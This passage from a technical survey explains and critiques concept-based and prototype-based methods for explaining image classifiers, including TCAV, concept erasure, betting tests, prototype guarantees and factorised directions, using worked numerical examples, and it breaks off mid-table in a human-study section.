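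A positive slope doesn't show that a concept is necessary or sufficient for the network's output. Suppose a network outputs "zebra" whenever 3h + 0.1s − 1 is above zero, where h is the strength of "horse-shaped" and s the strength of "striped". For pictures with h = s = 1, the value is 2.1. Increasing s always raises it, so the TCAV score for "striped" is 1, the maximum. But erasing the stripes leaves 2.0, which is still "zebra", so stripes aren't necessary. Erasing the horse shape instead leaves −0.9, so stripes aren't sufficient either.

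The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the score is min(2s, 1) − 0.5. At s = 1, a slight change in s doesn't affect the score, so the slope is zero. Yet setting s to 0 changes the class, and the score depends on no other concept, so "striped" is both necessary and sufficient.

TCAV scores can also be unstable. If everything after the chosen layer is linear, the slope is the same for every picture, so the score can only be 0 or 1. If that slope is close to zero, a slight change in the concept vector can flip the score. *α-TCAV* (2026) traces the problem to counting each picture as all or nothing, which can give the score a large variance that in some cases never vanishes. *ICON decomposition* (2026) reports that neighbouring layers often give inconsistent scores, and that a concept's score includes contributions from correlated concepts.

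### Concept vectors from text

Collecting pictures for hundreds of concepts is slow, and CLIP, a vision-language model, offers a faster way. It has one encoder for pictures and one for text, trained so that a picture and its caption are close together in a shared space. In zero-shot classification, CLIP classifies a picture without further training by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a deer".

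Canizales and colleagues put each concept word into dozens of captions ("a sketch of a …", "a blurry photo of the …"), run them through the text encoder, and average the resulting vectors. CLIP places text and pictures in separate parts of its embedding space, so they also subtract the average text vector from the concept vectors and the average picture vector from the picture vectors.

Explaining another network, such as ResNet18, requires translating between its representation and CLIP's. A linear map converts the network's representation into CLIP's by multiplying it by a matrix and adding constants. The matrix and constants are chosen to bring the result as close as possible to CLIP's encoding of the same pictures. A second map translates back.

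### Minimal sets of concepts

Canizales and colleagues split the classifier in two. The encoder turns the picture into a representation, and the head turns the representation into a class. One test of a set of concepts then works as follows:

1. Run the picture through the encoder and map the result into CLIP's space.
2. Erase some of the concepts there.
3. Map the edited representation back and run the head on it.
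4. Compare the class with the original one.

A concept-based abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that, if kept, preserves the predicted class no matter which other concepts in the vocabulary are erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the predicted class when all the others are kept. These are the logical definitions from earlier, except that each concept can only be kept or erased.

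A concept's strength can be negative, so each concept in an explanation has a sign. For example, a picture of a car may have a negative strength for "flight", which erasing "flight" raises to zero. Erasing a concept can therefore change the representation even when the picture lacks that concept. In one experiment, keeping only the negative strength of "flight" was enough for ResNet18 to output "car" for 88% of the car pictures.

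With 300 concepts, a candidate set of ten leaves 2^290 combinations of the others to check. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming the head is monotonic, meaning that restoring a concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. They then need only one run, with every concept outside the candidate set erased.

### Erasing a concept by hand

Suppose a representation is z = (1, 1) and the vocabulary has two concepts, c₁ = (1, 0) and c₂ = (0.6, 0.8). If we measure a concept's strength by its dot product with z, c₁ has strength 1 and c₂ has strength 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4.

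One way to erase c₁ is to subtract the part of z that lies along it. This leaves (0, 1) and reduces the strength of c₁ to zero. It also reduces the strength of c₂ from 1.4 to 0.8, because c₂ points partly in the same direction as c₁. If the predicted class then changes, we cannot tell which of the two concepts was responsible.

Ortho, the erasure method that Canizales and colleagues propose, looks for the closest vector r that has zero strength for the erased concepts and unchanged strength for the rest. Here r·c₁ = 0 makes the first entry 0, and r·c₂ = 1.4 makes the second 1.4/0.8 = 1.75. In general,

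r = z − CG⁺(Cᵀz − t).

C is the matrix whose columns are the concept vectors, and t lists the strengths we want. G = CᵀC measures how much the concepts overlap. G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G, a form of inverse that exists even when some concepts are combinations of others.

The new vector is longer than z, 1.75 compared with 1.41, but the paper defines concept strength as a cosine, which ignores length. The strength of c₂ therefore falls from 0.99 to 0.80 under both Ortho and plain subtraction, since (0, 1.75) and (0, 1) point the same way. The two edits would also have the same effect on a classifier like CLIP in this example, because it compares directions too. With more dimensions the edits generally differ, and Ortho at least changes the cosines of all the kept concepts by the same factor.

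Two older methods make different compromises. SpLiCE, which Usha Bhalla and colleagues published in 2024, first rebuilds the representation as a sum of as few concepts as possible, with no negative amounts. In the example, z = 0.25c₁ + 1.25c₂. Erasing c₁ means dropping its term, which leaves (0.75, 1):

| Method | Result | Strength of c₁ | Strength of c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.4 |
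| Plain subtraction | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Ortho | (0, 1.75) | 0 | 1.4 |
| SpLiCE | (0.75, 1) | 0.75 | 1.25 |

After SpLiCE, three quarters of c₁'s strength remains, because c₂ overlaps with it.

LEACE, by Nora Belrose and colleagues (2023), needs pictures labelled by whether the concept is present. From these it calculates the smallest change to the representations that removes all correlation with the labels, which guarantees that no linear classifier can detect the concept afterwards. It does not protect other concepts. If most pictures of the sea contain boats, erasing "sea" will remove some of "boat" as well.

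### Searching for the sets

Canizales and colleagues use three search programs. NaiveEnum tries each concept alone, then every pair, and never extends a set that already works. They stop the search at pairs because 300 concepts give 45,150 sets of one or two.

XpEnum relies on the rule that every sufficient set must overlap with every necessary one. Suppose a classifier outputs "ship" if it has "sea", or if it has "mast" and "hull" together. The search might run like this:

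1. Keep nothing. The class changes, so erasing all three concepts is enough to change it. Trimming that set one concept at a time gives the necessary set {sea, hull}.
2. Keep a smallest set that overlaps with {sea, hull}, say {sea}. The class stays, so {sea} is sufficient.
3. Find another overlapping set that does not contain {sea}. Keeping {hull} fails, so the other two, {sea, mast}, form a necessary set.
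4. Without "sea", the only smallest set that overlaps with both necessary sets is {mast, hull}. It is sufficient.
5. No further candidate exists, so the list is complete.

With hundreds of concepts, the list is too long to finish, so Canizales and colleagues stop XpEnum after 250 rounds. XpSatEnum then pools the sets found for all the pictures in a group and tries each set on every other picture. This favours explanations that many pictures share.

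With Ortho or SpLiCE, XpEnum took 5 to 10 minutes for 700 pictures. With LEACE, it often ran past the ten-hour limit because each new combination of concepts needs its own calculation.

### What the explanations look like

The experiments covered five classifiers: CLIP itself with 150 concepts, two versions of ResNet18 with 300, and two of VGG19 with 200. The pictures came from RIVAL10, which has ten ImageNet-based classes of animals and objects, and EuroSAT, which has satellite pictures of ten kinds of land. Each explanation covers what Canizales and colleagues call a behaviour, a group of pictures with the same outcome, such as all cars the network got right or all lakes it mistook for pasture.

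One picture can have thousands of explanations. XpSatEnum with Ortho found an average of 548 sufficient and 1,602 necessary sets for each correctly classified car, and over 10,000 sufficient sets for each lake mistaken for pasture. But for each of the four behaviours in the main results, five or fewer explanations were enough to cover every picture under the best erasure method, and ten or fewer were usually enough under the second best. When the pictures showing a behaviour were split in half, the most common explanations were also mostly the same in both halves.

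It is less surprising that five sets cover everything when there are thousands to choose from. The better evidence is that when Canizales and colleagues mixed several behaviours, individual explanations covered a much smaller share of the pictures, so the common explanations are at least partly specific to their own group.

Some of the explanations make sense. When VGG19 mistook deer for cars, erasing "traffic", "parking", "van" or "bus" changed the answer every time, though this group may contain only five pictures, since the shares reported for it are all multiples of 20%. Other explanations are strange. For CLIP on annual cropland, {fairy} and {coal} were among the five sufficient sets with the widest coverage. For ships, one was {boat, sausage, wreck, sea}. For VGG19 on cropland, "modest" alone was sufficient in 96% of pictures, "memorial" in 90% and "jacket" in 88%.

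Irrelevant concepts may be a sign of spurious reasoning in the classifier, as Canizales and colleagues assume, but "modest" probably has another explanation. Nobody can see "modest" in a satellite picture, so VGG19 is unlikely to detect it. More likely, the vector for the word happens to point roughly where the network represents something about fields, and the vocabulary contains no better name for it. An odd name is a reason to look at the pictures before concluding that the classifier is at fault.

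### How well the assumptions hold

#### A monotonic head

To test monotonicity, Canizales and colleagues took the 50 most widely shared sufficient sets of each behaviour and restored up to ten random concepts, one at a time. The predicted class stayed the same between 52.5% of the time (rivers mistaken for cropland) and 99.1% (lakes mistaken for pasture). They conclude that sufficiency holds in the great majority of cases near the tested point, though 52.5% is barely a majority. Restoring a concept can change the prediction because it may favour another class, as "road" may favour "truck" over "car". The reported sets are therefore sufficient when everything else in the vocabulary is erased, but not necessarily when some of it is restored.

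For necessary sets, they prove that the simpler definition gives the same minimal sets even if the head is not monotonic, and say that violations of monotonicity do not affect the correctness of their programs. The proof is sound, but two of the programs trim sets one concept at a time. As with the ladybug, this trimming can stop too early when the classifier is not monotonic, so these programs may report sets that are not minimal. NaiveEnum avoids this error because it starts with the smallest sets.

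#### A vocabulary that contains what the network uses

Canizales and colleagues build the vocabulary from about 13,000 words that are common in captions of everyday photographs. They remove words without a clear meaning, near-duplicates, and words too similar to the class names, then keep the words with the greatest average strength in the network's representations. If the class name "car" is removed, the nearest word left may be "taxi", and we may learn little more from {taxi} as an explanation for "car" than that the network recognised a car.

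Erasing every concept in the vocabulary at once tests whether the vocabulary can explain a prediction. If the class stays the same, something the vocabulary doesn't name was enough for the decision. With 150 concepts, the class changed for at least three quarters of the RIVAL10 pictures under CLIP, whichever erasure method was used. Pictures whose class stayed the same were excluded before the search for explanations, so "every picture" in the coverage results means every picture that the vocabulary could explain.

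Even for those pictures, the named concepts don't cover the whole representation. CLIP's space has 512 dimensions, and erasing 150 concepts with Ortho removes at most 150 of them. At least 362 dimensions therefore remain in every test, and a sufficient set of concepts is sufficient only together with them.

#### Accurate maps between networks

A concept that is gone from CLIP's space may return when the representation is mapped back. Canizales and colleagues measured this with separately trained concept detectors, for which 1 means that a concept is present and 0 that it is absent. These are the readings for "horns" in pictures that scored high for it:

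| Network | Original | Mapped to CLIP and back | "Horns" erased in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

Erasure lowered the reading each time but never brought it close to zero. In VGG19, the round trip alone removed more than half of the reading, which was more than the erasure removed. This loss may come from compressing 4,096 numbers into 512. The paper counts a lower reading as a pass, which is a much weaker condition than the definition of erasure, and it reports the full set of checks for only a couple of concepts.

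#### Erasure that leaves other concepts alone

Ortho protects the other concepts, but it can make the representation much longer when one of them is similar to the erased concept. Canizales and colleagues drop one of any two words whose vectors have a cosine above 0.9. At that limit, with c₂ = (0.9, 0.436), erasing c₁ from (1, 1) while preserving c₂ gives (0, 3.06), which is more than twice as long as the original. The head may never have been trained on a representation like that, so missingness bias can occur inside the network too.

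The erasure methods disagree a great deal on what is necessary. All the figures below come from NaiveEnum and give the average number of necessary sets per picture that contain one or two concepts:

| Pictures | Ortho | SpLiCE | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, correct (ResNet18) | 3.5 | 10.4 | 258.6 |
| Trucks, misclassified (ResNet18) | 400.9 | 43.1 | 420.9 |
| Cropland, correct (ResNet18) | 267.7 | 1.6 | 723.5 |
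| Cats, correct (VGG19) | 48.1 | not used | 792.9 |

For the cars, erasing "civic" changed the class in 88% of pictures with LEACE and 47% with SpLiCE. Ortho's most widely shared necessary set had six concepts and covered only 19%. LEACE may remove concepts more thoroughly, or it may do more damage to the rest of the representation. Erasing random directions of the same size would help to show which, because if this changed the class just as often, it would suggest damage.

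Erasing a concept from the representation also differs from removing it from the picture. Canizales and colleagues used an image generator to remove necessary sets of concepts, such as {sea, freight} for ships, from the photographs. The class stayed the same for 96% of the edited pictures, and the "sea" concept was still positive in the representation. They suggest that the encoder infers the sea from its context. Or the vector for "sea" may respond to ships, since captions often mention the two together. In that case, finding "sea" necessary would partly mean that the ship is necessary, and the network might not rely on water at all.

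Repeated evidence is also a problem inside the network. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) edits concept directions in vision-language models that answer questions about capital cities. It removes a concept's component from the normal run to test whether the component is necessary, and adds it to a run on a plain grey image to test whether it is sufficient. In one setting, adding the component for the country restored about 85% of the answers, but that component was both necessary and sufficient in only 15% of examples.

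### Testing importance by betting

Erasure always sets a concept to zero, which may be an unnatural value. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, compare real representations instead, and test whether a concept and the classifier's score are statistically related. They have three versions of the question:

- Does the score vary with the concept across many pictures?
- Does it still do so once we know the strengths of all the other concepts? "Stick" may go along with "dog" in general but add nothing once we know about "tail" and "paws".
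- For one particular picture, does fixing this concept at its observed strength change the spread of scores, given a few other concepts already fixed?

To answer the third question for "water" in a photograph of a dog, the method draws one group of stored representations that match the photograph on "tail" and another group that match it on both "tail" and "water". It then runs the head on both groups and compares the scores.

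The comparison takes the form of a game. A player starts with a wealth of 1 and bets, round after round, that the two groups differ. After each round,

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × payoff),

with the stake and payoff both between −1 and 1. The payoff comes from a rule, learned from earlier rounds, that tries to tell the groups apart. If they do not differ, the payoff averages zero and no strategy can expect to profit, so the chance of ever reaching a wealth of 20 is at most 1 in 20. Reaching 20 therefore counts as evidence at the usual 5% level. As *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) explains, a test of this kind may stop at any time, because the wealth itself measures the evidence.

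Concepts can be ranked by how quickly their wealth reaches the threshold. With a stake of 0.5 and a steady payoff of 0.5, wealth grows by a quarter each round and passes 20 after 14 rounds. With a payoff of 0.1, it takes 62 rounds. Testing many concepts requires higher thresholds. For 20 concepts, the first to count as important must reach a wealth of 400, the second 200 and the third 133, which keeps the expected share of false findings at or below 5%.

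A concept can be important in this sense even if erasing it wouldn't change the classifier's score. For example, the score might be the first number in the representation and the concept the second. Erasing the concept would never change the score, but if the two numbers tend to rise together in real pictures, the score varies with the concept, and the first test will rate the concept as important. Teneggi and Sulam give a short proof of the same point. The second test can remove this error only if the vocabulary includes what the classifier uses.

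They tried the tests on eight vision-language models. For each of ten kinds of animal, they tested ten attributes the animal has and ten it lacks. When they counted the ten highest-ranked attributes as important, the first test had an F1 score of 0.65 and the second 0.57. (F1 combines the share of selected attributes that are correct with the share of correct attributes that are selected.) A simpler approach, which trains a separate linear model on the concepts, scored 0.53. Picking ten attributes at random would score 0.5 on average, so the advantage is modest. The measure also assumes that a model never uses the absence of an attribute, but Canizales and colleagues found many explanations with negative concepts.

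The test for single pictures reached 0.93 on photographs of birds. The concepts there came from human labels, and the seven present attributes were those most typical of the species, which makes them easier to find. On Imagenette, where the models had to estimate the concepts, the rankings from different models agreed less (0.59, compared with 0.81 for the birds, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). In one photograph of an English springer in water, "fishing" was important, although it might not be for the breed as a whole.

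### Explaining CLIP's own predictions

CLIP compares a picture with a class name as vectors in a space that also contains concepts. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, use this shared space to write a prediction as a sum over concepts. Their method, EZPC, calculates how strongly the picture and the class name express each of several thousand concepts. It multiplies the two strengths for each concept and adds the products to get the class score.

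They start with CLIP's own text vectors for the concepts and adjust them in training. One part of the objective keeps the vectors close to where they started, so that their names still fit. The other makes EZPC's scores match CLIP's. The table shows accuracy in per cent, as a harmonic mean over classes that were and were not in the training data. Z-CBM is another method that rebuilds predictions from concepts:

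| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | Birds (CUB) | ImageNet-1k | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 40.8 | 69.3 | 47.4 | 53.0 | 36.2 |
| EZPC | 40.3 | 68.2 | 46.5 | 48.1 | 35.2 |
| Z-CBM | 36.5 | 58.5 | 18.9 | 46.2 | 35.7 |
| SpLiCE | 27.0 | 38.9 | 7.0 | 30.0 | 28.2 |

SpLiCE's low accuracy, especially on birds, is consistent with what Canizales and colleagues found. They had to stop using SpLiCE with VGG19 because rebuilding the representation often changed the predicted class before they had erased anything.

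The two parts of EZPC's objective conflict. Giving 100 times more weight to matching CLIP raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 68.2% to 69.2%, but unrelated concepts then appeared among the top ten. Some appear even at the lower weight. The explanation for "cardinal" included "a red head" but also "a pack of dholes", and the one for "sea" included "a hammock" although there was no hammock in the picture.

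Ozdemir and colleagues call the explanations faithful by construction because the concept scores add up exactly to EZPC's prediction. However, that prediction sometimes differs from CLIP's. Similar accuracy doesn't show that the two models make the same predictions, since two classifiers can be right equally often on different pictures.

The concepts that contribute most to the winning class also may not be the necessary ones, meaning those whose removal would change the prediction. Suppose "sea" scores 0.60 and "lake" 0.55. "Beach" contributes 0.25 to "sea" and 0.24 to "lake", while "reef" contributes 0.08 and 0.01. Removing "beach" leaves "sea" ahead by 0.35 to 0.31, but removing "reef" puts "lake" ahead by 0.54 to 0.52. An explanation that lists contributions to the winning class would rank "beach" far above "reef", although only "reef" is necessary. Because EZPC's score is a sum, this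 check only takes subtraction and doesn't require erasing anything from CLIP.

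## Using features the network has learned as units

Canizales and colleagues found that "modest" was sufficient for cropland, probably because their vocabulary had no better name for what the network had detected. Taking the units from the network itself avoids this problem, because nobody has to guess in advance which features the network uses. These units can be prototypes (stored pieces of training images), single neurons, or directions that an algorithm finds in the internal representation. But they come with labels like "neuron 212" or "factor 3", so someone has to work out afterwards what each one means.

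### Classifying by resemblance to prototypes

ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, has prototypes built into the classifier. An encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors, such as 7 by 7, each describing one area. During training, the network also picks out prototypes, usually 10 per class, which are vectors from areas of training images. It then classifies a picture in three steps:

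1. Compare every vector in the grid with every prototype, and give each pair a similarity score.
2. Keep each prototype's highest score anywhere in the picture. This is the prototype's activation.
3. Multiply the activations by fixed weights and add them up for each class.

The explanation shows the most active prototypes, often ten, beside the areas they matched. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, show how this can mislead. Their example is a network that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins, with names added to the prototypes for readability:

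| Prototype | Activation | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

"Royal" beats "emperor" by 115 to 47, and an explanation limited to the top prototype would be "royal beak". In another picture with the same royal-beak activation, the two emperor features might have activations of 6 and 7. "Emperor" would then win by 137 to 115, but the explanation would still be "royal beak".

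An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about the internal representation that guarantees the class. It applies the logical definition of sufficiency to prototypes instead of pixels. The simplest version lists prototypes from most to least active until the class is certain, so no unlisted prototype can be more active than the last one listed. For the penguin, "royal beak, 8" is not enough, because the other activations could also be as high as 8. Adding "emperor neck patch, 3" limits the remaining three activations to at most 3. Even in the worst case for "royal", with the emperor beak and the belly at 3 and the crest at 0, "royal" wins by 95 to 81. The neck patch is evidence for the wrong class, but it belongs in the explanation because its low activation rules out stronger evidence for "emperor".

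Two other versions list distances between areas and prototypes. If an area's vector is at distance 1 from prototype A, and A is at distance 5 from B, the vector must be between 4 and 6 from B. Two known distances give tighter limits, because the vector must lie where two spheres meet. If the spheres have radii of 3 and 4 and their centres are 5 apart, the points where they meet fit inside a sphere of radius 2.4. The program adds pairs of areas and prototypes until these limits guarantee the class, then removes any pair that the guarantee doesn't need. This takes only arithmetic, so it avoids the slow verifiers that Bassan and Katz needed for pixels.

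#### How many prototypes a guarantee needs

Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven collections of images. These are the average sizes for four of them, using the ranked list and the version based on a single distance at a time:

| Images | Prototypes in list, correct predictions | Prototypes in list, wrong predictions | Pairs, correct predictions | Pairs, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
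| CIFAR-10 | 36.9 | 61.9 | 6.6 | 19.4 |
| Cars | 12.3 | 140.6 | 992 | 31,634 |
| Pets | 67.9 | 122.8 | 749 | 18,130 |
| Birds (CUB200) | 217 | 352 | 671 | 98,000 |

The average list was longer than ten prototypes for every collection except handwritten digits. Soria and colleagues conclude from this that nearly all of the original ten-prototype explanations are misleading, but that doesn't follow from averages. Correctly classified cars needed 12.3 prototypes on average, so many of them may have needed ten or fewer.

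Wrong predictions had larger explanations, and Soria and colleagues suggest using explanation size as a sign that the network is uncertain. For every misclassified bird in the sample, the distance version needed all 98,000 pairings of the 49 areas with the 2,000 prototypes. Loose distance limits probably explain this, since the ranked list needed an average of only 352 prototypes to guarantee wrong predictions for birds.

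They acknowledge that explanations with thousands of pairs are too big for people to use, and that the prototypes aren't directly linked to human concepts. They regard the size of the explanations as a finding about prototype networks, which people often describe as interpretable by design.

#### Other prototype networks

*Beyond L2* (Soria et al., 2026) extends the method to networks that measure similarity differently. TesNet compares the angles between vectors, so the limits come from distances on a sphere. Each Gaussian prototype has its own spread, which the method converts back into ordinary distances. PIP-Net makes the similarities in each area add up to 1, so if one prototype has 0.9, no other can have more than 0.1. ProtoPool subtracts a prototype's average similarity across the image from its highest, and the method puts limits on both numbers.

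The ranked list works for all of these networks and counts the same thing in each:

| Network | Flowers | Pets | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 199 | 99 | 314 |
| PIP-Net | 135 | 131 | 18 |
| TesNet | 295 | about 16 | 58 |
| Gaussian prototypes | 257 | 63 | 95 |
| ProtoPool | not trained | not trained | 67 |

(The figure of 16 comes from the reported share, 4.4% of 370 prototypes.)

Because most weights in PIP-Net's last layer are zero, another version of the method can start with every prototype that has a nonzero weight for the predicted class. This version shortened the explanations to 103 prototypes for flowers and 30 for pets, but lengthened them to about 216 for birds. TesNet's explanations are smaller than PIP-Net's for pets, although Soria and colleagues say that PIP-Net has the smallest on all three collections. Their claim that sparse last layers make guarantees easier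 to obtain is better supported, since fewer prototypes can affect each class.

The versions based on distances did not scale as well, and ran out of time on the birds for TesNet and Gaussian prototypes. Sizes also varied a lot between images. PIP-Net's average for birds was 18, with a standard deviation of 38, so the lists for some bird images were far longer.

### Fixing neurons in the last hidden layer

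Most classifiers have no prototypes, but they usually end with a linear layer, which computes each class score as a weighted sum of neuron values. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) uses those neurons as units. It looks for a prime implicant, a minimal set of neurons whose values guarantee the class whatever values the other neurons take.

Suppose a network classifies pictures as "cat" or "dog" using three neurons, each with an activation between 0 and 1. For one picture, the activations are x = (0.9, 0.8, 0.1). Let Δ be each neuron's weight for "cat" minus its weight for "dog", here (2, 1, −1), and let the bias difference δ be zero. The margin of "cat" over "dog" is 1.8 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 2.5.

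To test a set S of neurons, we fix those in S at their observed values and give each of the others the value that is worst for "cat". The worst-case margin is

Γ(S) = δ + Σ xᵢΔᵢ (for neurons in S) + Σ min(0, Δᵢ) (for the others).

Neurons 1 and 2 do the least for "cat" at 0, while neuron 3 does the most harm at 1:

| Neurons fixed | Worst-case margin | "Cat" guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | No |
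| 1 | 1.8 + 0 − 1 = 0.8 | Yes |
| 2 | 0 + 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 | No |
| 3 | 0 + 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 | No |
| 2 and 3 | 0 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | Yes |

Neuron 1 alone is a minimal sufficient set, and neurons 2 and 3 together are another. OPTIMUS-Prime starts with all neurons fixed and releases them one at a time, as long as the margin stays above zero. If it tries neuron 1 first, it ends with {2, 3}. If it starts with any other neuron, it ends with {1}. Both answers are correct, but a user who sees {2, 3} would not know that neuron 1 alone is also sufficient. By the duality described earlier, the minimal sets that could change the class are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, so the class cannot change unless neuron 1 does.

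The paper's formal definition of minimality mistakenly requires only that releasing *some* neuron in the set would break the guarantee. Under that definition, {1, 2} would be minimal because releasing neuron 1 breaks the guarantee. The proof in the appendix uses the correct condition, that releasing *any* neuron in the set would break it.

With more than two classes, the margin has to stay positive against every rival, and a neuron may help against one rival and not another. Hoarau and colleagues tried three orders on a small network that distinguishes cats, dogs and birds using 512 neurons:

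| Which neuron to release next | Average neurons kept, of 512 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The next in the network's own numbering | 434 | 5 ms |
| The one with the smallest total contribution | 372 | 6 ms |
| The one that leaves the largest worst-case margin | 354 | 331 ms |

Even the best order kept 354 neurons, or 69% of the total. Such a set may be minimal, but people are unlikely to read an explanation with that many unnamed parts.

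#### What the guarantee covers

The calculation needs a limit on each activation, but many networks use ReLUs, which have no upper limit. If neuron 3 in the example could take any positive value, a large enough value would always change the prediction from "cat", so every explanation would have to include that neuron. The minimal sets would be {1, 3} and {2, 3}. With 1,000 classes, most neurons probably favour at least one rival class, so every explanation would have to include nearly all of them. Hoarau and colleagues avoid this by building their network with sigmoids, which keep activations between 0 and 1. For other networks, they suggest estimating limits from sampled images, but this would give only a statistical guarantee.

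The last layer must also be linear. The test network had two layers after the encoder. Hoarau and colleagues replaced them with a single linear layer before computing explanations, so the guarantee applies to the modified network.

The worst case includes combinations of activations that may never occur for any image. This makes the guarantee stronger than necessary, but it also weakens the claim that the set is minimal. If neuron 3 never went above 0.5 for real images, neuron 2 would be sufficient alone, with a margin of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Even if two neurons always rise and fall together, the test still includes the case where one is at 0.9 and the other at 0. Hoarau and colleagues often found several neurons that encoded the same concept, which they call harmless. This redundancy doesn't affect sufficiency, but it probably helps explain why the sets are so large.

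Finally, the guarantee does not cover the picture shown to the user. Hoarau and colleagues draw a heatmap of the pixels that influenced the chosen neurons, using Integrated Gradients or a faster method called DeepLIFT. But the activation of neuron 1 came from the whole image. If we kept only the highlighted pixels, that activation might fall from 0.9 to 0.3, and the worst-case margin would then fall to 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. In their numerical evaluation, they measure the number of neurons and the running time, but not whether the highlighted pixels preserve the class. It is also hard to show a neuron like neuron 3 in a heatmap, because it is in the explanation for its low activation.

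Prototype networks have a similar problem. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the usual heatmap is just a prototype's grid of similarity scores, enlarged to the size of the image. This assumes that each position in the grid still corresponds to the same place in the image. Wang and Lu's finding that a cue's influence spreads to other positions is a reason to doubt this.

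### Finding directions by factorising activations

A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, or to only part of an idea that is spread over many neurons. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) reports that weighted combinations of neurons were, on average, more coherent than single neurons. Such a combination is a direction in the network's internal representation, like a concept vector, but an algorithm can find it without labelled examples.

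A common way to find directions is non-negative matrix factorisation. Given many pictures of one class, it approximates the network's activations for each picture as a sum of a few shared directions, none in a negative amount. The factorisation is A ≈ UWᵀ, where A contains the activations, W contains the directions, and U contains the amount of each direction in each picture. ICE (2021) and CRAFT (2023) both use this method.

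A close approximation of a representation can still change the classifier's answer. Suppose a representation is (5, 0.6, 0.5), and the classifier answers "train" when the second number is greater than the third. Approximating it as (5, 0.5, 0.6) gives a squared error of only 0.02 but changes the class. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, found a real example with a ResNet-34. When they took pictures of trains that the network had classified correctly and replaced their representations with CRAFT's approximations, only 40% of the pictures kept their class.

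FACE adds a penalty for changing the network's predictions. It minimises

½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL(h(A) ‖ h(UWᵀ)).

The first term is the approximation error. In the second, h gives the predicted class probabilities, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the probabilities computed from the approximation differ from the original ones. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. On ImageNet, even a very small weight of 0.00001 helped, while weights of 1,000 or more made the explanations worse.

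Bhusal and colleagues describe the penalty as a guarantee of faithfulness, because the total difference between the probabilities is at most √(2 · KL). For the ResNet-34 on ImageNet, FACE's average KL was 0.220, compared with 0.240 for CRAFT and 0.359 for ICE. A KL of 0.220 gives a limit of 0.66, so up to a third of the probability could still move from some classes to others. On celebrity faces, where FACE's average was 0.021, up to about a tenth could move.

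To test the directions, Bhusal and colleagues calculated insertion and deletion scores from the network's accuracy, starting insertion from a blank representation. Their deletion score is the area *above* the curve, so high scores are good for both tests. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, repeated the comparison on 500 ImageNet classes instead of 10 and added their own method, LAD:

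| Method | Insertion, 10 classes | Deletion, 10 classes | Insertion, 500 classes | Deletion, 500 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.908 | 0.484 | 0.907 | 0.545 |
| CRAFT | 0.932 | 0.752 | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| FACE | 0.969 | 0.891 | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| LAD | not tested | not tested | 0.973 | 0.902 |

FACE kept its advantage over the two older methods on many more classes. The advantage was largest for deletion, so FACE's top directions contain more of the information the network depends on. It nearly disappeared on the celebrity faces, where FACE had a deletion score of 0.635 and CRAFT 0.604. Missingness bias may also affect these scores, since a blank representation is an unnatural input.

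LAD gives its units names but has less freedom to discover them. A language model proposes 25 concepts for each class, and CLIP estimates how strongly each concept appears in each area of the training pictures. LAD keeps these estimates fixed and learns only the directions. Its lower deletion score is consistent with the network using evidence that the 25 names do not cover, and the score rose to 0.956 with 100 names. The names are also less reliable on new pictures, because LAD estimates the concepts' strengths there from the learned directions, without CLIP.

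### Whether people recognise the features

Bhusal and colleagues found that FACE's directions sometimes differ from what people would expect. For rabbits, CRAFT's most important direction highlighted the head, while FACE's highlighted fur on the body. For people with grey hair, CRAFT highlighted the hair and FACE highlighted facial features. Bhusal and colleagues take this as evidence that the network relies on the face. FACE's better scores give some support, but "facial features" is a reader's description of the highlighted patches, and the researchers did not test what happens when the faces change and the hair stays the same. They acknowledge that they did not test whether people understand the directions.

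A direction may mean different things in different pictures. In examples from Akash and colleagues, LAD's "maple neck" consistently highlighted the neck, but FACE's leading direction for electric guitars highlighted a different part in each photograph, so no single part name would fit it.

Prototypes can be just as hard to recognise. The survey *This looks like what?* (2025) gives the example of a bird that a prototype network matched to several prototypes with similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993, although people may not see the resemblance. A guarantee based on those scores would still hold, but readers would learn very little from the explanation "this looks like that".

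Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured recognition directly, with 377 participants and six vision transformers. They found features with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each patch's representation from a long list of learned directions, using only a few at a time (38 in this study). Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a feature, heatmaps showing where, and an artificial image made to activate it. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new picture or described it in words:

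| Network | Location score (chance = 50) | Fit of description (chance = 0.19) | Agreement between people | Confidence, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
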